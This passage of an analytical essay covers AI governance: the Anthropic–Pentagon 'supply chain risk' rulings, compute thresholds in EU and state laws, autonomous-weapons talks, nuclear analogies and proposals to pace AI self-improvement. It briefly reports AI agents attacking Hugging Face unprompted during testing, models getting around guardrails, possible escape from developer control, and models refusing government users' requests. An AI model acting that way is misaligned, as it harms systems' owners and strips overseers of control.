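Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, a broader law from 2018, also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. In April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, let the designation under the 2018 law stand while it considered the case.

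Judge Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The evidence showed that once the military has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The government had retreated from its claim about a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public, and she set aside the designation under the "adversary" law. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever supplier it liked.

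On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges' view that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, the law applies to a company that openly controls what its product will do.

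The majority answered the point about back doors by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old model "trapped in amber." The judges also had some evidence that restrictions get in the way, noting that Claude had more than once failed to do what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and she saw no sign of malice in it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

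The courts also interpreted the events of the same week in February differently. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech, which was that the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Lin thought the public quarrel provoked the punishment, and pointed to Hegseth's complaints about "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric." Amodei's final refusal was itself a public statement, so the timing does not show which court is right.

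Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at people who subvert systems by deception, and that a company honestly enforcing its stated terms was not doing that. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now one designation is void and the other is in force. Neither court had to decide whether existing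 law is enough to govern AI in war.

### Where the continuity argument comes in

The Pentagon's continuity argument in the contract clause is that a model is equipment, the law already governs what soldiers do with equipment, and so AI needs no added limits. Eisenhower's officials reached the same conclusion about nuclear weapons.

In the same memorandum, Hegseth wrote that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade," so he did not base his demand on AI's resemblance to older tools. Officials in the 1950s also thought nuclear weapons were decisive and still wanted to treat them like other munitions. A technology can transform war and still be subject to existing rules, as aircraft did when the rule against attacking civilians continued to apply to pilots.

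Hegseth treated the novelty of AI as a reason to remove old barriers, which he called "vestiges of legacy information technology and modes of warfare," but never considered whether it might also be a reason for a new limit. Dulles at least tried to address that question for nuclear weapons by claiming that small ones would spare civilians, which other people could check. Hegseth made no comparable claim about AI.

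Unlike the demand for any lawful use, the designation depends on AI being different from ordinary equipment. Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the Pentagon would be operating a black box. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was "still unpredictable." These worries are sensible, but in this dispute the government used them only against Anthropic. They apply to every supplier's models, and they are also a reason to keep a model from choosing whom to kill, which was half of Anthropic's position.

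Anthropic's case rests only partly on AI being different from other technologies. Its objection to autonomous weapons is one that any manufacturer might make, but its objection to surveillance depends on the claim that AI has changed what the law has to deal with.

Calling AI ordinary leaves open which ordinary thing it resembles, a question that also arose with tear gas in Vietnam. The Pentagon and CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, make comparisons that favor their own sides. The Pentagon compares AI with weapons, and an artillery shell comes without conditions. CCIA compares it with commercial software, which usually comes with a license, and sees the two exclusions as open licensing terms of a familiar sort.

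### Who decides, and who has to justify

Treating nuclear weapons as ordinary tended to move decisions from the president toward commanders. "Any lawful use" removes a private company's say but leaves the president's authority intact. The closest nuclear parallel to the company's say is the Atomic Energy Commission's custody of the bombs, though the parallel is loose because the commission was a public agency that answered to the president. The clause is also poor evidence of how carefully officers will use AI, since the Pentagon could adopt strict rules of its own. But a secretary of defense can relax an internal rule alone, whereas changing a contract takes the supplier's agreement.

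The demand more clearly shifts the burden of proof. While Anthropic's exclusions were in force, the Pentagon had to ask for an exception and give a reason. Under "any lawful use," an objector has to show that a use is illegal, which is difficult when the use is secret. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that insists on a restriction may also have to defend itself against the charge that it is a security risk, before judges who defer to the Pentagon on such questions.

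Hegseth's memorandum will probably affect preparation most. He told the armed services to redesign their procedures around AI, and he made military exercises that leave AI out subject to a funding review. The forces do not yet depend on AI as much as they depended on nuclear weapons in 1959, when Radford said it would take five years to rebuild them to fight without those weapons. In March the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, but it planned to switch to another model. A military that can change suppliers easily may still find it hard to fight without AI.

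The dispute has so far set a precedent about refusing the Pentagon, but not about autonomous killing. The facts that Lin set out include no case of the military using Claude in a fully autonomous weapon or for mass surveillance of Americans, and no plan to do so. Hegseth may have cared more about the principle than about either use. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared treatment similar to Anthropic's, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with doubts about being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

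## Where law treats some AI as a separate category

Anthropic's two exclusions covered only its own product. Legislators and diplomats who want special rules for some AI have to define which AI they mean, in terms that will still make sense for systems nobody has built yet. The UN commission that defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948 could start from a physical fact, whether an explosive releases nuclear energy. No such natural boundary separates a spam filter from a model that can break into a bank's computers.

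### Counting arithmetic

Most laws on advanced AI rely on training compute, the number of operations (additions and multiplications) used to train a model, which its developer can count. As a rule of thumb, training a large language model takes about six operations for each adjustable number in the model, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion adjustable numbers on 25 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 6 followed by 25 zeros.

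The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk." These are models about as capable as the most advanced ones, whose failures could spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold, for example because many businesses depend on it. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

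California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks. A catastrophe here means a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction or by escaping its developer's control.

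The threshold came from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect on January 1, 2027, closely follow California's law. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois goes further than either state by requiring annual outside audits of large developers starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

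Training compute is a practical legal test because developers can estimate it before training starts, and it costs so much that a high threshold exempts most small companies. But compute is only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Better training methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary models will rise above it, and if legislators never change it, the "frontier" category will come to cover much of the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

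### Testing for hacking skill instead

Trump took office promising to remove restrictions on AI. The Arms Control Association attributes his later caution partly to evidence of models getting around their guardrails and partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding flaws in software. His executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a category called the "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong in it, using classified tests of their hacking skill.

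This is a more direct test than counting operations because it measures something people fear, but it doesn't cover any other danger. The tests are secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. The consequences are mild, since developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days, according to Politico's reporting in SiliconANGLE (2026).

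The order also contains a continuity argument, which treats AI as a new tool for committing existing crimes. It tells the attorney general to enforce the existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. This works well enough for human criminals but less well for the July break-in at Hugging Face, because laws against computer crime mostly depend on what a person intended, and nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack the company.

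Trump specified that the order does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that the White House also posted on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. So the government singled out a class of models because of the danger they pose while insisting that it was not regulating them.

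### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a company with $300 million in annual revenue trains the model described above, with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. It then uses another 5 × 10²⁵ to teach the model to reason and use software, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. The model is a good general assistant but mediocre at hacking. In February 2027 the company offers it to the public in Europe and the United States.

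| Rule | Main test | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Covered, unless the company shows that it poses no systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Covered, with the lighter duties of a smaller developer |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | A frontier model, but the company is too small for the main duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Covered, with lighter duties and no outside audit |
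| June 2 order | Classified tests of hacking skill | Not covered |

No state's frontier AI law would have applied if the company had stopped after the first round of training. If its revenue doubled, all three states would require it to publish a safety plan for the same model.

If a smaller company used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that was very good at finding flaws in software, the model would fall below every compute threshold in the table. The European Commission might still designate it, but otherwise only the June order would single it out, and the company could decline to take part. California's legislators foresaw this problem in SB 53. One of the law's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), is that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need more legislation.

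### Should the law regulate uses?

The main objection to all these laws is that they regulate the technology instead of its harmful uses. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Nobody can make motors safe against every use, so on this view the law should regulate the bomb. Newsom made a related argument in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He objected that it covered large models whether or not anyone used them in risky ways, and that small specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

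The objection is strong for everyday harms. A bank that turns down loan applicants because of their race breaks the law whether it relies on a frontier model, a spreadsheet or a clerk. A regulator can learn very little about the harm from the model's size, and the bank knows more about its lending than the model's developer does.

But some dangers arise before there is a use to regulate. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. California's law partly addresses such cases by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models and send summaries to the state. Another reason to regulate developers is that they can test a general-purpose model once for everyone, whereas a hospital or a school cannot inspect it thoroughly. And once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can use the model for anything, so rules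 on use affect only people who obey them or get caught.

The state laws are also less demanding than the objection suggests. They mostly require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Someone who opposes licensing powerful models could consistently support these requirements, as Narayanan and Kapoor largely do. The European Union regulates both models and uses, with separate rules for risky applications such as hiring.

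Trump's main objection to state laws, set out in an executive order of December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), is that fifty sets of rules would burden American companies in a race with adversaries. That is a fair general warning, but it doesn't fit the frontier laws well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' rules as substantially harmonized and already a national standard in practice. Congress could still replace them. Pillsbury (2026) mentions a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

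The civilian laws mostly leave out the armed forces. The EU Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. So these laws did little to restrict which uses were lawful when the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of AI.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

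The Pentagon has had a separate policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Its Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition is from the 2023 version, which Trump told Hegseth to update. It covers a weapon that an operator watches and can stop, as long as the weapon does not wait for the operator's approval. A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has selected counts as only semi-autonomous.

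This definition depends on what a weapon does, so a weapon can meet it without anything as advanced as a frontier model. For decades, some ships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. The directive exempts such defensive systems from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need before development and again before fielding. It does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

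The directive requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," although people often describe it as requiring a human "in the loop." A commander might satisfy this by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, and then letting the weapon pick out individual vehicles. Senior officials decide what is appropriate, and the Pentagon can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

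The expert group at the UN talks in Geneva has used similar language. In its 2025 working text, the group described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks.

Governments have argued for years over how to define autonomous weapons because the definition can determine what a ban would cover. In 2018 China proposed a very narrow definition under which, among other criteria, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and learn on its own in unexpected ways. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a government could agree to ban it and give up almost nothing. A broad definition would cover ships' guns that navies already rely on, and navies will resist any ban that includes them.

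### Why Washington and Moscow resist

According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, the US government largely prefers to let each country control its own weapons in line with international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war. Russia has also long held that existing law is enough. This is the classic continuity argument for weapons, which holds that a machine that cannot meet the rules on sparing civilians is already illegal to use, and one that can needs no special ban. American officials have added that better sensors and more precise targeting could save civilian lives.

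More than 100 countries disagree and say autonomous weapons create entirely new problems. One difficulty is that the existing rules require people to make judgments, such as whether an attack is worth the likely civilian deaths. If a commander releases a thousand drones that choose their own targets over several hours, nobody may judge any particular attack. The law still applies to the commander, but it's much less clear what the commander has to know.

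The Pentagon's directive counts somewhat against the American argument, because a government that thought these weapons were like any others would have little need for a special review of them. American officials could answer that they object to a treaty, not to having rules. But a defense secretary can rewrite a directive, whereas other countries would notice if the United States left a treaty.

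Both governments also have a plainer motive. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reports that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons want fewer restrictions on building them. This doesn't make the legal argument wrong, but it does suggest that neither government would drop its opposition just because someone answered that argument.

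### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they restrict. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Decisions require consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 members can block them.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, entered the November 2026 review conference asking for a binding treaty within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a less demanding proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates then weakened it. Under one draft, the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary," which would have put the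 continuity argument into the mandate. Later drafts replaced the protocol with an "instrument" that had binding and non-binding elements.

By 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, supporters had retreated to a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 the proposal contained neither. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding.

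Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more hopeful and called the outcome a significant achievement, though she admitted that it might fall short. Governments set a deadline for a text, but they had already given the expert group a similar task in 2023, and Russia and the United States kept their vetoes over what the text says and whether it is binding. Løvold's reading therefore seems closer to what happened. Countries that want a ban can still write one elsewhere without Russia and the United States. It would bind only the countries that joined, but the nuclear resolutions of the 1960s show that even a vote the great powers reject can oblige them to keep explaining themselves.

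### Keeping nuclear launch in human hands

Governments have found it easier to agree that people should control nuclear weapons, and several have said so in writing. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That year the United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

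These statements are public and written, but none is a treaty, and none includes a way to check what a government does. Russia has not joined the Western commitment or the Lima statement.

The Western wording also covers actions that inform a decision, such as judging whether a warning of incoming missiles is real. The Lima statement mentions only the decision itself, so a president who gives the order after an AI system has supplied all the information would comply with it. Herbert Lin warned about this case in his study of AI and nuclear weapons. The narrower wording may have been necessary to get China to agree, and it still rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself.

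### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the order's instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term. Trump later called people who kept using it "the enemy."

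Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system that outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. But the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which is broader and covers any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people set. Under this definition, the tool that hospitals bought to predict sepsis and a model that can break into a government network both count as Super Intelligence.

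Eisenhower's officials tried to remove the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons by making nuclear weapons sound ordinary. Trump's order can remove a distinction just as well by making ordinary software sound extraordinary, because a term applied to everything no longer distinguishes anything. Melvin Laird objected to the term "CBW" (chemical and biological warfare) in 1969 for much the same reason.

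Grouping technologies under one name can also encourage restraint. Because the smallest atomic shell and the hydrogen bomb were both called "nuclear weapons", people's fear of the bomb extended to the shell. Similarly, the new name might make officials more careful with every kind of AI. In early December, Trump said the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for some caution (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). But most people in the 1950s never handled a nuclear weapon, whereas many people now use AI every day, so they may be more likely to conclude that superintelligence is harmless than that their email filter is dangerous.

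So far the order has changed little in law. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The June order on covered frontier models still depends on the National Security Agency's tests. A change of name seems to have fairly little effect on a category with its own legal definition.

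Public debate is more exposed to the renaming. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence, which in federal usage would now mean a ban on all AI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would reserve the term for models that have reached or are close to superintelligence in the usual sense, and Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence." Federal agencies have used the new term inconsistently. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science," but half of the 12 projects on its list had "AI" in their names.

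The order's most lasting effect may come from a less noticed instruction that gives Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, including possible changes to the definition of AI. Kratsios could use the new name to distinguish the most capable systems from the rest. If he proposes applying it to everything the old definition covers, Congress will need another term for the systems that worry it most.

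## How far the nuclear comparison carries over to AI

Legal categories like "frontier model" determine which rules developers have to follow. The norm against using nuclear weapons went further, because it led governments to expect that nobody would use them. Researchers who want something similar for AI have often turned to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so.

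### What researchers use the comparison for

The works cover the bomb's early years, great-power rivalry, international agencies and treaties, and domestic safety rules. Some borrow ideas from nuclear strategy. One proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which rival powers would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening each other's computing infrastructure. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, so AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will hold their rivals back. Hatz also finds that nuclear history makes ambitious plans respectable. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, is a precedent for proposing an international monopoly on computing power.

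Critics answer that the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI software is also hard to detect, private companies lead the research, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

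That is true, but it is a weak claim, since almost any history can supply a warning. Hatz's sample also leans toward people who find the comparison useful, because she left out works that discuss it without drawing recommendations from nuclear history. Most of the works she describes are about who may build or own a technology, and norms come up mainly as a fallback when nobody can verify a treaty.

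In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), Eoin McNamara says he thinks an international treaty could stigmatize especially dangerous kinds of AI. But he uses "nuclear taboo" to mean the stigma on countries that operate outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is a stigma on acquiring nuclear weapons, which is different from a stigma on using them.

### What made the nuclear line hold

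If a government exploded a nuclear weapon in a war, everyone would know within hours. Using AI mostly involves no such visible, discrete act. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced some services of Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Days later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, could say only that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, and that investigations were continuing. If the victim of an attack can't be certain that the attacker used AI, other governments can hardly condemn the attacker for breaking a norm against using it.

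AI also has no catastrophe that people remember. Several works that Hatz reviews contrast the disagreement about AI's risks with the world's reaction to Hiroshima. The July break-in at Hugging Face alarmed specialists, but most people could not cite it as the reason for a rule on AI. Governments can sometimes act before a disaster, as they did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995, but few armies needed that weapon.

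Only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon when Johnson spoke in Detroit in 1964. Control of AI is only partly this concentrated. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and Burnham could consult the heads of two of them in one day. But nuclear weapons are hard to copy well, as Eoin McNamara observes, while many AI technologies are easy to copy once someone has paid to invent them. A spy who steals a bomb design still has to find uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it.

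The comparison also holds only partly for central authority. In the United States, only the president can order the use of a nuclear weapon, whereas ordinary users decide how to use AI many millions of times a day. The decision to train a new frontier model is much more centralized, but the few executives who make it do not answer to voters.

Nuclear explosives had little civilian use, as Project Plowshare showed, while AI has a great deal. This difference matters, but critics sometimes make too much of it. Nuclear technology as a whole has many civilian uses, including power stations and medicine, and the norm that lasted applied only to explosions. AI's usefulness therefore rules out a norm against all of it, but not a norm against a narrow and dangerous part, if people can agree on what that part is.

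The non-use norm also had years to become a habit. AI norms will have this advantage only in part, because AI keeps changing and a habit of restraint toward one generation of models may be a poor guide to how people treat the next. A norm can start quickly, as the nuclear one did, but Johnson's nineteen years of non-use impressed people because nuclear weapons were still recognizably the same kind of thing at the end of them. In 2023 Anthropic's staff were copying short pieces of code out of chatbots, and by 2026 their agents could hand hours of work to other agents. In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

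### Non-use of something people use every day

More than a billion people use AI, so a norm against using it at all would make no sense. The norm against nuclear use ruled out only exploding the weapons in war, and a norm for AI would likewise have to rule out a particular act.

That act could be a use of AI, such as letting a model launch missiles, or a step in developing it, such as letting a model build its successor. A rule about development would resemble the 1963 test ban more than the non-use norm.

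Another difficulty, which the literature on the analogy tends to overlook, is that unused nuclear weapons were still valuable to their owners because they deterred attacks, whereas a model that nobody runs earns no money and defends nobody. A government could therefore observe the nuclear norm for years and give up little until a crisis came, while a company or an army that holds back from a useful application of AI loses the benefits every day. So norms of non-use are most likely to take hold where AI would add little, or where its owners are afraid of it themselves.

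### Three lines against Schelling's tests

Schelling thought other lines in war were all-or-none, like the nuclear one. He said the United States could give an ally $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and people would still see sending a single company of American infantry as greater participation. His examples suggest four tests for a proposed line in AI.

| Test | Training-compute threshold | Human control of nuclear launch | AI improving itself without human direction |
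|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see a crossing? | Only if they can track the chips | Perhaps not until a launch | Only with access to the company |
| Does a small crossing count? | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Is it hard to stop after crossing? | No | Yes | Probably |
| Do people already see it as different? | Mainly specialists do | Yes | Increasingly |

A compute threshold is precise, but models do not suddenly change when they pass it. An arbitrary line can still work, as when drivers keep to one side of the road because everyone else does. But a developer whose competitors stop at a compute threshold gains nothing by stopping there too, and the laws that use these thresholds don't require it to stop.

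Compute may be more useful for checking whether developers respect some other line. According to Hatz, several researchers compare advanced chips with uranium because both are physical and come from a limited number of suppliers. Mauricio Baker argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear treaties, if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. But chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does little good once someone has released a trained model.

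A rule that humans must control nuclear launch does best on these tests, largely because people already fear nuclear weapons. Few governments have such weapons, their leaders control them closely, and letting a machine fire them has no civilian use. The rule is also easy to accept, because no leader is known to want a machine to make this decision. Its main weakness is that outsiders can't see inside another country's command system.

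Governments could easily blur a limit on autonomous military AI. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This covers far more than the nuclear launch decisions in the Lima statement of 2024. But the word "major" would let a government argue that its autonomous attack was a minor one, and the line against nuclear use never allowed an excuse based on size. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In September the two presidents had also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety and, according to the White House, to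 call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The name is impressive, but it doesn't specify what either country should refrain from doing.

### Burnham's line in the sand

On November 30, 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called a dangerous tipping point. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his proposal that countries agree on one core principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems." Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under its four guardrails, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check developers' work, and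 AI would serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham relied on advice from de Zoete and Burnikell, who direct the AI Security Institute, a government research body (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Liam Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces the passages that Burnham read to the committee. The directors believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but they were "highly uncertain" about this and about whether AI could build better AI entirely on its own.

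People wanted a line against nuclear use partly because it would be hard to find a natural place to stop once it was crossed. It may be just as hard to find one in AI self-improvement if each generation of AI builds the next. In June, Anthropic asked AI companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*).

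There may be no clear point at which AI takes over its own development. Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. It also said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor. If agents write all the code next year and choose most of the experiments the year after, while a manager still approves a summary every Friday, people could reasonably disagree about whether humans are still directing the work. The change would have come in small steps, as the spread of tear gas in Vietnam did.

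Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether a company had crossed the line. Byrne, a member of Parliament, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. A company may have good reasons to keep its research methods from competitors, but other companies and governments will not trust a line if they can't check whether it has been crossed.

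The principle of human control is harder to follow than the norm against nuclear use, which a government can obey by doing nothing. Restraint alone won't keep an AI system under control, because control depends on methods that may fail. A developer could therefore break the principle while sincerely trying to follow it. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations," according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

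### Turning a process into an act

On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei published a proposal that would set a more definite boundary on self-improvement. After training each model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also calls for legal speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law Amodei has in mind would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

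A waiting period fits Schelling's tests better than a general promise to keep control. Whether researchers used the model on the tenth day is a yes-or-no question, and an inspector with access to the company's records could answer it. Some of the terms are still vague, because Anthropic has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research aims to improve capabilities.

The larger problem is that the rule delays self-improvement without forbidding it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. In his optimistic case, six more generations of Claude would separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so the 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks in total. The legal version would add roughly 12 to 18 months, which is long enough to matter if governments and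 researchers use the time well. Amodei called Anthropic's version an experiment and a first small step, and said the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

A rule that a named person must approve each large training run would come closer to the rule for nuclear weapons. Such runs are expensive, need many chips and have a definite start. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that human approval in general can become a formality, and that could happen here too. A model might also improve without a large training run. Still, the rule would give outsiders a specific decision to ask about.

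### What it costs to call AI exceptional

Treating AI as exceptional has its own dangers, such as secrecy, and nuclear history has examples of them. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose work Hatz summarizes, argue that secrecy can badly damage an organization's deliberations and the trust that countries need to cooperate. Secrecy may not even protect the secret for long, as the Soviet spies showed.

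Another danger is a race, because leaders who think AI will decide which countries are great powers have a strong reason to hurry. Eoin McNamara warns that talk of an AI arms race intensifies competition and could lead to unsafe practices. He notes that Putin has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear program. Even people who want to slow down can reason this way. Amodei, for example, rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

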